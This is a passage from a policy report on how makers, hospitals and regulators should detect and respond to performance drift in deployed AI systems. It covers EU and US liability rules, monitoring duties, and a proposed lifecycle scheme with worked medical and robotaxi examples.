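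The FDA replied that clearance of one product doesn't prove that a company will develop the next one well. It also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice mistakes. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that when a mammography tool flags a suspicious area, a doctor often can't tell whether it is right without a biopsy. RSNA, a society of radiologists, objected that the exemption would admit new products as well as updates to old ones.

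Harrison.ai and the FDA both cited the same statistic: over several years, the FDA put every application for one type of detection software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing. Harrison.ai takes this as a sign that the FDA demands the wrong evidence, and the FDA as a sign that even experienced makers need checking. The statistic doesn't settle which of them is right, because a hold shows only that the FDA wasn't satisfied with an application. It would help to know how often the extra testing revealed a tool that would have harmed patients.

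The FDA was right to refuse Harrison.ai's request. The company was asking to widen what its products do, and a maker should need outside approval for that. The case for speed is much stronger when a maker wants to restore performance that a tool has lost, because waiting leaves patients with the worse version. A change control plan works well for such repairs, especially if the maker pairs it with a monitoring plan, as Yoo and Bailey describe in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

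The worry that plans let makers approve their own updates is partly justified. The FDA approves the pass mark, but the maker collects the data, runs the test and decides whether the update has passed. The FDA doesn't intend to review those changes again, even when the maker later submits another application. Outsiders can't easily check the updates either, because none of the public summaries in the radiology review included performance monitoring or drift triggers.

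Publishing the result of each test when an update comes out would largely answer this worry without delaying the update. For high-risk tools, an independent laboratory could also keep data from recent patients that the maker never sees, and test each new version on it. With the data already in place, this might take only a few days, and it would give better evidence that a repair had worked than a maker's own test on old scans.

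## Who is answerable when the domain no longer fits

Fresh test data can show whether a repair works, but somebody first has to notice that the system needs one. If nobody does and a patient is hurt, someone has to decide who should have noticed and who should pay. EU law gives most of the parties written duties in advance, while US law leaves more of these decisions to the courts after an injury.

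| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What EU law requires of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Results from many sites, if operators send them | The model, its threshold and the declaration | Monitor the system for life; compensate people injured by a defect |
| Operator, such as a hospital | Its own equipment, patients and diagnoses | Whether and how staff use the system | Follow the instructions, monitor, report and suspend use |
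| Individual user, such as a radiologist | One case at a time | Their own decision | Mostly national rules on professional care |
| Supplier of a component or base model | Its own changes, but often not their effects | The component | Agree in writing to help the maker; compensate people injured by a defective component |
| Owner of the surroundings, such as a road authority | Planned works and upgrades | The road or the equipment | No general duty to tell the AI's maker |
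| Regulator | Reports from many makers and operators | Whether the system stays on the market | Investigate risks and order corrections |

Waymo is both maker and operator, so it could restrict its cars within a day without asking anyone else. Dividing responsibility is harder when a company makes the tool and a hospital uses it.

### What the maker has to watch

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, requires makers of high-risk systems ("providers" in the Act) to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. *Recital 155*, on the same site, extends this to "other devices and software", which would cover a hospital scanner, although a recital explains the law and isn't binding by itself.

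The weak point is the supply of data. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers", the Act's word for operators, but gives makers no right to demand it. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. Some described slow approvals for sharing data, which limited what makers could monitor. Others said makers had no meaningful way to monitor their own products. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, and it should use them to specify what data hospitals ought to send.

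### What the operator and its staff have to do

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires operators to follow the maker's instructions and to put competent people with enough authority in charge of oversight. An operator that controls the input data must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. A hospital arguably has some of this control because it chooses its own scanners.

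The operator must also monitor the system as the instructions describe. If the operator has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Michigan's committee chose to switch off its sepsis alerts, but a European hospital in a similar position might be required to do so once these duties apply to medical devices in August 2028.

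Few hospitals seem ready for this. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which only 29% of AI device users considered themselves familiar with the EU's device and surveillance rules. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that, in a national sample of US hospitals, 58.1% monitored their AI after introducing it and 47.4% didn't evaluate its accuracy in use.

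An individual radiologist is even less likely to notice a decline. Suppose six radiologists share the work at the hospital where the brain-bleed tool's misses rose from 5 a quarter to 12. Each now finds about two missed bleeds a quarter instead of one, which wouldn't alarm anybody. Radiologists still owe each patient proper care, as some of Chow and colleagues' interviewees stressed, but only the hospital can add up the tool's misses.

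Operators must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is too short for many injury claims. Under the EU's new liability rules, a patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A hospital that keeps logs for only six months could therefore delete the best evidence before the patient knows there is a case.

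### How an operator can become the maker

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the maker's duties pass to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose. For example, if a hospital set up a general-purpose chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the hospital would become the maker of a high-risk system.

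The original maker then stops being responsible for that system under the Act, but it must help the new maker. Under an amendment from July 2026, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original maker can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could do that with one sentence in its terms, and the hospital would then have the maker's duties without the information it needs to carry them out.

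The rule could also discourage sensible repairs. If scanner software raises a tool's scores and the hospital's physicist raises the threshold to match, the physicist may have substantially modified the tool. A cautious hospital would wait for the maker to do it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank, reports that the EU's AI Office is developing guidelines on both substantial modification and responsibility along the chain of suppliers. The guidelines should specify which local adjustments a hospital can make to a tool without being treated as its maker.

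### Suppliers and base models

Anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's maker what information and technical access to provide. Free open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. The agreement helps when a base model changes inside a medical device, provided that it requires notice before an update.

A company that retrains a base model can become responsible for the model itself. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a test based on whether the retraining uses a third of the original computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold would be 10<sup>25</sup>, and a medical software company that used 10<sup>22</sup> would reach a thousandth of it. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the underlying question is whether the change significantly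 affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Computation is a crude measure of this, because a short round of training on bad examples can do a lot of damage. The company would still be responsible for the finished medical device, whoever was responsible for the model.

### Those who change the surroundings

A scanner manufacturer knows how its update changes the images but usually not which AI tools analyze them. The AI Act's rule on written agreements doesn't help, because the manufacturer supplies the hospital, not the AI's maker. The hospital's IT department is in a better position. It is legally part of the operator, so if it knows about the update, the hospital can't easily claim ignorance.

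Road authorities have no similar link to the companies whose cars use their roads. Britain can require traffic authorities to publish closures and speed limits digitally, which is unusual because it places a duty on the party that changes the road. It is reasonable to require authorities to announce changes, but not to judge how those changes affect every AI system. For example, a town can report that a tram line opens in May, but it can't test each company's cars beside the trams.

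Regulators can compare reports from many companies and order a system off the market, which makes them useful for getting a reluctant maker or hospital to act. But they depend on others to send those reports, and their investigations take time, so they can't replace the people who see the system every day.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The AI Act sets duties and penalties, but compensation for injured people comes mainly from other laws. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, will cover products that companies first supply or use commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected the date in May because the original wording covered only products launched after 9 December, which left those launched on that day under neither the old law nor the new one.

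Under the Directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Software counts as a product, even if it runs in the cloud. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination by itself, so if a recruitment tool drifted and began rejecting older applicants, they would have to bring a claim under another law.

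The old law largely treated a product as out of its maker's control once it was sold, but the new law treats software as within the maker's control for as long as the maker can supply updates. During that time, the maker can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after sale if the cause was its software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety.

According to its recitals, the EU Directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates. A maker may stop updating a tool, but it may have to pay if the missing update leads to an injury. It isn't responsible if it sent the update and the owner didn't install it. A car owner who ignored a safety update and was then injured could get less compensation, or none.

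Products already on the market stay under the old law. But under the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the change came from a software update or continuous learning. A large update in 2027 could therefore bring a tool from 2024 under the new rules. This gives the tool's maker a reason to keep updates small.

National parliaments must write the Directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, counted three countries that had finished and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) noted that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

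The Directive doesn't cover an operator's own carelessness, so a patient who wants to sue the hospital has to rely on national law, which differs between countries. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new ones, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act isn't a substitute for liability rules, because it doesn't specify when a hospital that ignored its monitoring duty must compensate a patient.

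### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American patients usually sue for negligence, which requires them to show that someone caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. They can also sue a maker over a defective product, but courts have found product liability law harder to apply to software than to physical goods. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) draws on 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software, so there is little precedent.

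Two of those cases suggest how courts might divide responsibility between developers, who can face claims over design, and hospitals, which can face claims over maintenance. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court sided with plaintiffs who blamed a confusing screen in drug-management software, which had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients sued a hospital for failing to update the software on a surgical microscope.

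A contract can shift responsibility towards the operator. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, the software licence left the final interpretation of heart scans to the clinic. According to Black's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the court held that the developer therefore owed no duty of care on that point. Under the EU Directive, however, a contract cannot limit a maker's liability to an injured person.

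US law may also reward makers for building models that are hard to understand. Stanford HAI suggests that a poor but opaque model is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a better one that is easy to explain, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. The EU rules discourage opacity. If a patient has a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

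### A new scanner that nobody mentioned

Suppose a hospital in the EU buys the brain-bleed tool in 2029, when all these rules apply. A year later it replaces its CT scanner without telling the tool's maker. Missed bleeds rise from 5 to 12 a quarter, and one patient whose scan waited for hours suffers permanent brain damage.

The patient would probably do best to sue the maker. In deciding whether the tool was defective, the court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with it, and makers of imaging AI know that hospitals replace scanners. It would help the maker if the manual listed the tested scanners and this one wasn't among them, but that might not be enough, because under the recitals a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

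The maker could reply that the tool worked when it was sold and that only the new scanner caused the problem. This defence fails if the maker could still send updates and the court attributes the problem to the software or to the lack of a necessary update. The maker could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. But most countries would judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the maker knew, and Grampian's results have been public for years. Finland doesn't allow this second defence.

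The maker owes the patient the same compensation even though the hospital didn't report its new equipment, but national law may let the maker recover part of that money from the hospital. A court might well find that the hospital was careless, especially if the instructions required such reports.

Proving that the scanner caused this particular miss is harder. The tool would have missed about 5 of the 12 bleeds anyway, so if the new scanner only added misses, the chance that it caused any one of them is

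(12 − 5) / 12 ≈ 58%

American courts generally require a cause to be more likely than not, so 58% is just enough. If misses had risen only to 9, the chance would be 4 in 9, or 44%. The scanner would then have caused four misses, but none of the nine patients could prove from these figures that theirs was one of them. EU courts can presume that the defect caused the harm if proof is excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect is a likely cause. National courts will have to decide whether 44% is likely enough.

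The patient may have better evidence if the maker recalibrates the tool for the new scanner, because an expert can then run the corrected version on the patient's stored scan. If it flags the bleed that the original version missed, the patient's case is much stronger. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to keep the images, the logs and the tool's version number.

### Should the maker or the hospital answer for it?

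The best argument for holding the maker responsible is that only the maker can learn from many hospitals at once. If three hospitals install the same scanner and each sees a few extra misses, each might blame chance, while the maker could see the pattern. The maker can also test the scanner once for everybody. If 200 hospitals use the scanner, leaving the testing to them could mean 200 tests, most of them run by people who have never calibrated a model.

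Makers can fairly say that they don't own the scanners and can't act on a change they don't know about. But the image header usually names the scanner and often its software version, so a tool could alert its maker when an unfamiliar scanner appears. Headers are sometimes misleading, as with the identical labels on different CT reconstructions. A maker that checked the headers and was misled has a decent excuse for missing a change, unlike one that never checked.

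The argument for holding the hospital responsible is that it knows about the new scanner months in advance. It can run the tool on a few patients' stored images, ask the maker for advice, or switch the tool off on the first morning. If the maker always paid, the hospital would have less reason to do any of this.

Hospitals reply that they don't know what a model depends on. The person who orders the scanner may never have seen the AI's manual. Hospitals therefore shouldn't be expected to predict how new equipment will affect the model, but they should still tell the maker about it, since sending an email takes no expertise.

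The maker should therefore compensate the patient, as the EU rules will probably require, and recover a share from the hospital only if the maker had clearly asked it to report new scanners. If the manual never mentioned new scanners, the maker should pay the full amount. Leaving everything to a licence, as *HeartWise* may encourage, puts too much of the risk on clinics that can't inspect the software.

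### Hospitals too small to test

Article 26 has no exemption for small hospitals. Suppose one sees 5 brain bleeds a quarter. If the tool misses 10% of bleeds with the old scanner, the chance that it misses at least one in a quarter is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. If the new scanner raises the miss rate to 24%, the chance becomes 1 − 0.76<sup>5</sup>, or 75%. A quarter with one miss is therefore unremarkable with either scanner, and the hospital could wait years for convincing evidence that the miss rate has risen.

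Some radiologists interviewed by Chow and colleagues suggested regional networks that share staff and expertise. Ten such hospitals would together see 50 bleeds a quarter, as many as the larger one. They should group their results by scanner model as well as by hospital, so that pooling doesn't hide a problem with one scanner.

Cuocolo and colleagues want makers to give every hospital access to combined performance data and to review it with the hospitals every 6 to 12 months. That would help with slow drift, but it is too slow for a sudden change such as a new scanner. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* recommends keeping a local set of reference cases and running the tool on it regularly. This would reveal a change in the model, but not one in the scanner, because the stored images came from the old scanner.

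A small hospital's safest option is to use the tool only with equipment the maker has tested, and to pause it after any change until the maker confirms that it still works. If the maker won't confirm this, the hospital should stop using the tool. Its radiologists can still read every scan, though perhaps not in the best order.

### When the maker no longer exists

If the maker goes bankrupt, the tool may keep running on the hospital's computers with nobody to recalibrate it or compare results across sites. The AI Act covers a small part of this. If a serious incident occurs and the hospital can't reach the maker, the hospital must report it to the authorities in the maker's place. The hospital must also keep monitoring the tool, though nobody will update the instructions for doing so.

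Compensation depends partly on where the maker was based. If it was outside the EU, an injured patient can also claim from the importer or from the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If it was inside the EU and is bankrupt, the patient may have nobody to sue under the Directive unless a supplier's component was defective, although the maker's insurance might still pay. The Directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.

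Someone may buy the product, as is happening with Character.AI. Under Article 25, a buyer that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes on the maker's duties. In theory the original maker must then explain the system's known weaknesses, but after a bankruptcy the people who knew about them may have left.

If a hospital hires a contractor to retrain an abandoned tool, either the hospital or the contractor could become its new maker. Most hospitals would do better to set a date to stop using the tool, and to stop sooner if the scanner changes. Before buying any tool, a hospital should ask for a list of the scanners and software versions the maker tested, with the results for each, because if the company fails, there may be nobody left to ask.

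## A lifecycle scheme for redefining the domain

A hospital that asks which scanners a maker has tested already has the start of a declaration it can check. Engineers, doctors and lawyers have published proposals for most of the rest, and together these give a scheme with seven parts:

- a declaration written as assumptions that somebody can test;
- a monitor for each assumption;
- thresholds that start a review;
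- a named person who can narrow use at once;
- stronger evidence for widening the domain than for narrowing it;
- notice to everyone affected;
- an expiry date.

The combination of parts, the deadlines and the rule that use ends on the expiry date are this report's own synthesis. Several parts of the scheme are in use, but nobody has tried the whole.

The case for building the scheme around monitoring dates from 2019, when the FDA was deciding how to regulate medical algorithms that keep learning. Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019) that regulators should concentrate more on continuous monitoring and less on advance plans for changing an algorithm. They thought the distinction between locked and learning algorithms missed the main risks, such as changes in the patients. Mia's results in Grampian later supported this, since Mia was a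 locked algorithm. But the paper probably undervalued advance plans, which are useful once monitoring has found a problem to fix. Contrary to the paper's advice, the FDA authorised change plans before finishing its guidance on AI devices, which covers monitoring.

### Assumptions that somebody can test

The assumption that a system's inputs will be "photographs of welds" is hard to test because it is vague. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) describes a more precise specification from Confiance.ai, a French research programme, for an AI system that looks for welding defects. The programme's experts specified the brightness of the image and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 mm. A program can check all of these conditions before the image reaches the AI system.

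Limits like these leave out how people use the system. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, recommends that makers of automated vehicles also write a "concept of operations", which describes, for example, how a trip starts and what remote staff do. Other industries, including defence and oil and gas, already use such documents. A concept of operations would have helped the Thai eye clinics, where the patients and images matched the declared domain but nobody had arranged for a specialist to review rejected photographs.

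Railway researchers criticize ODDs because the world has too many conditions to list, which *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) calls the "state explosion problem." Ten conditions with five possible values each give 5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 million, combinations. The study proposes a different kind of model, which it is developing for a hypothetical driverless version of Berlin's S-Bahn.

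A declaration needs to list only the assumptions that the safety case relies on, not every combination of conditions. A chatbot's maker can't list every conversation, but it can state that it has tested replies to suicidal users in five languages, and then count how often such conversations happen in a language it hasn't tested.

Some assumptions will still be missing. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) accept that any set of indicators may be insufficient in an open world. They propose a second layer that checks the indicators themselves. If an accident happens without any detailed indicator having crossed its threshold, the set has a gap. This check is sensible, but it may reveal a gap only after someone has been hurt. The team, most of whom work for Volkswagen companies, calls the proposal initial work and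 reports no trial on a fleet.

### Working out what a change affects

When something changes, somebody has to find out which assumptions depend on it, a task engineers call change-impact analysis. *Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* (2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes a version for ODDs. Engineers first link each element of the ODD to the hazards and safety requirements that depend on it. When an element changes, a program follows the links and lists what they need to recheck.

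The program can also compare two environments using broader categories. Suppose a company wants to move a warehouse vehicle onto public roads. Warehouse workers and pedestrians both belong to the category "Humans at Risk", so the engineers can start from the requirements they wrote for workers.

For the new tram line, the links might connect trams to braking, right of way and the places where a car may stop. The robotaxi company could test those without redoing its evidence on other topics, such as night-time lighting.

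Fraunhofer IESE has tried its methods on automated vehicles and mobile robots, in publicly funded projects and with industrial customers. It also sells help with these methods, and its account gives no figures for the work saved or the effects missed. The program can follow only links that somebody has recorded, and before the upgrades in Grampian, hardly anyone would have recorded one between Mia's threshold and version 1.7 of the mammography software.

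Germany also has the most complete published lifecycle for ODD. DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), numbered DIN DKE SPEC 99004, has eleven phases, from the overall lifecycle and the operational concept through risk analysis and design to operation and monitoring. It comes from safe.trAIn, a research project led by Siemens, according to VDE's *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025). Engineers write the monitoring strategy during design, which is the right time because a monitor may need a sensor that is hard to add later, as was the case with the runway monitor that couldn't check for fog.

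The specification mainly provides a way to describe conditions. DIN says the document doesn't set the ODD requirements for safety functions such as detecting people in a hazardous area, or describe the ODD of any particular route. There has also been little opportunity to test it in practice. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, write that railways use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it. They add that detecting drift is feasible, but that if the model needs retraining, changing the ODD as well is "costly and long".

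### From an alarm to a restriction

An alarm does little good if nobody has to act on it. In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) criticises organisations that only produce dashboards and reports, and proposes tying each result to a decision about whether the system may stay in use. The evaluation used facial recognition systems, so it doesn't show whether the idea would work in hospitals or on roads.

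The safety engineers Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) that a company must respond to every incident, including near misses, rather than wait for a clear trend in crashes. By that standard, Waymo should have begun its review when the first car entered the Phoenix roadworks on 11 April 2026, not nine days later, after five more cars had done the same.

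A review can lead to restrictions short of a shutdown. Ratiu and colleagues describe a range, from driving more slowly to keeping cars out of an area and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. To choose between them, an operator can use the four factors that Rotalinti and colleagues recommend for medical AI: the speed of the drift, its size, its cause and the harm it could do. One useful measure of size is the share of patients whose care would change. Rotalinti and colleagues also recommend investigating unexpected improvements, since a tool that suddenly finds more disease may be raising more false alarms.

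The person who can narrow a system's use should be close to it, as Michigan's committee and Waymo's safety staff were. This part of the scheme was tried in practice when Waymo restricted driving on the day of the flood, according to its filing with NHTSA. Waymo didn't need to understand the whole problem first. Afterwards, the maker should correct its estimate of the risk. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) shows how to do this with measurements from operation, using the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself.

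The scheme's many monitors could still raise too many false alarms. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses testing by betting, a method that lets people check the results continuously without each check adding to the chance of error.

Suppose an eye-screening tool normally rejects 20% of photographs. The clinic starts with an imaginary stake of 1, doubles it after each rejected photograph and multiplies it by 0.75 after each accepted one. At the normal rate the bet is fair:

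0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the clinic watches. If rejections rise to 40%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 30 photographs. By contrast, an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated on 20 working days, would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The stake shrinks while nothing is wrong, so the clinic has to restart occasionally, and each restart carries a new false alarm risk of up to 5%.

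### Widening, notice and expiry

Wrongly narrowing a domain reduces service for a while, but wrongly widening it can injure people. The maker or operator should therefore be able to narrow use on reasonable suspicion, but should widen it only after a test that someone else has checked. California already works roughly like this. Waymo needed no permission for its same-day restriction, but the California Public Utilities Commission took 198 days, from 28 January to 14 August 2026, to approve the passenger safety plan for Waymo's larger area, which the DMV had already approved.

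If leaving a domain takes an hour and returning takes seven months, companies will hesitate to leave. The maker should therefore write the test for returning before anything goes wrong, and regulators should have a deadline. Restoring a use that the evidence covered before should also require less new evidence than adding a new group of patients.

Notice has to reach people who can act on it, including staff, other operators with the same equipment, and patients whose results will take longer. For vehicles, a shared data format could help. *OpenODD* (2025), from the standards body ASAM, is a free format for describing an ODD and the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. A fleet could use it to receive a new limit as data, without waiting for someone to read a letter.

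An expiry date prompts a review even when monitoring misses a change. Solozobov (2026) studies fraud detection, credit scoring and clinical risk systems, whose users learn the outcome days to months after each decision, while the evidence ages. Solozobov rates the evidence for completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness, and adds a gate that checks whether it is still good enough to support a decision. A reviewer could apply the same four criteria to the maker's evidence at renewal.

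Expiry dates are mostly untried for operating domains. California's permits have no end date. Certificates for car software updates last three years, but they cover the manufacturer's procedures rather than the conditions in which a car may drive.

A small clinic might not be able to afford to do all this itself, so the maker should run the tests. The clinic would only name one person who can pause the tool, report its equipment and send in simple counts. Automation may lower the cost further. According to INSEAD's *Continuous monitoring is necessary to reduce risk in AI*, Babic's team suggested in 2019 that AI systems might one day monitor each other. That would need care, because two systems trained on similar photographs may both fail with the same camera.

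The deadlines in this table suit a medical tool. A robotaxi fleet would need shorter ones.

| Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | What allows use to continue, resume or widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator orders new equipment or software | Operator tells the maker, which decides whether to test | 30 days before installation | Maker confirms that it has tested the new item |
| A condition outside the declaration appears | Operator's named person | Same day | Return to a declared condition, or a pass in the agreed test |
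| Warning threshold crossed | Operator and maker | Start checking within 5 working days | Use continues during the check |
| Action threshold crossed, or serious harm | Operator for its own site, maker for all sites | Operator at once, maker within 1 working day | The repair passes on new cases |
| Maker or supplier changes the software | Maker | Test and notice before release | The new version also matches the original |
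| Maker wants new users, places or purposes | Regulator or independent assessor | Answer within 90 days, with no use before then | Fresh evidence from the new part of the domain |
| Maker doesn't answer the operator | Operator, then the regulator | Operator alerts the regulator after 10 working days | Restriction stays until somebody tests the system |
| Declaration nears its expiry date | Regulator or independent assessor | Maker applies 60 days before, and use ends on the date | Recent evidence from current equipment and users |

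### A new camera at an eye clinic

Suppose a clinic uses an AI tool to look for diabetic eye disease. Every day the tool reads photographs of about 40 patients, four of whom have disease that needs a specialist. It normally catches 95% of these patients and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The declaration lists two cameras. The clinic replaces its camera with an unlisted model and forgets to tell the tool's maker. The days below are working days.

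On day 1, the tool reads the camera's name in the first image header, finds that it isn't on the list and withholds the result. The lead nurse, who has the power to narrow use, can't go back to the old camera because the clinic has sold it, so she pauses the tool's results, sends the photographs to human graders and tells the maker. Patients hear that they will get their results in two days instead of on the spot. The tool keeps running in the background, where it can't affect care.

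It isn't obvious that pausing is right, because nobody yet knows whether the camera does any harm. Suppose there is a one in five chance that it has cut the tool's sensitivity from 95% to 80%. The expected number of extra missed patients is

0.2 × 4 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.12 a day

or about one every eight days. If graders can read everything within two days, a pause is clearly better. But suppose the clinic is remote and one patient in ten never comes back for a delayed result. A full pause would then lose 0.4 patients with disease a day, more than three times as many as the camera might. That clinic should keep referring the patients the tool flags and ask graders to check the rest. A person with the power to narrow use needs this kind of middle option as well as an off switch.

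**Day 2.** The maker looks through the headers it receives and finds three similar clinics that have just bought the same camera model. It tells every clinic with the tool that it hasn't tested this camera, and the three pause their results too. Its engineers list the claims that depend on the camera, which are sensitivity, false alarms, rejected photographs and upload time. The claims about who may use the tool don't need rechecking.

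From day 3 to day 9, the four clinics photograph 1,120 patients. The graders finish on day 11 and find disease in 112 of them. To compare the tool with the graders, the maker needs the tool's scores, the image headers and the graders' answers, but no names. The tool has flagged 108 of the 112 patients with disease, but also 141 of the 1,008 without it (14%). The new camera makes healthy eyes look slightly more diseased.

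A maker may not want to share such figures, because rivals could use them in their advertising. On day 2, it only has to publish the camera's name and a warning. But clinics can require the final results in their contracts, and a regulator can refuse to renew a declaration without them.

On day 12, the maker raises the threshold for this camera. The new threshold can't be fairly tested on the patients used to set it, so the test uses patients the clinics photographed from day 10 onwards. An eye hospital holds the graders' answers and does the scoring itself.

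On day 18, the hospital has results for 100 patients with the disease and 900 without it. To pass, the tool must catch at least 92 of the 100 and flag no more than 72 of the 900 (8%). If its sensitivity had fallen to 85%, it would catch 92 or more only about 3% of the time, compared with about 94% of the time if its sensitivity were still 95%. The tool catches 94 and wrongly flags 54, so it passes.

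**Day 19.** The maker adds the camera and its threshold to the declaration and notifies the clinics. In the United States, it could do this so quickly only if an authorised change plan covered new cameras. Otherwise it would probably have to apply again, and the pause could last for months.

On day 20, the lead nurse turns the results back on. By then, 760 of the clinic's patients have waited for a grader. The new entry expires after a year because 100 patients are too few to check every group. If 33 of them were over 60 and the tool caught 30 of those, its sensitivity for older people could still be as low as 80%, so graders keep reading a sample of older patients' photographs.

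The clinic could have avoided most of the delay by telling the maker about the new camera when it placed the order. It could then have photographed patients with both cameras and kept using the tool with the old one until the tests were finished.
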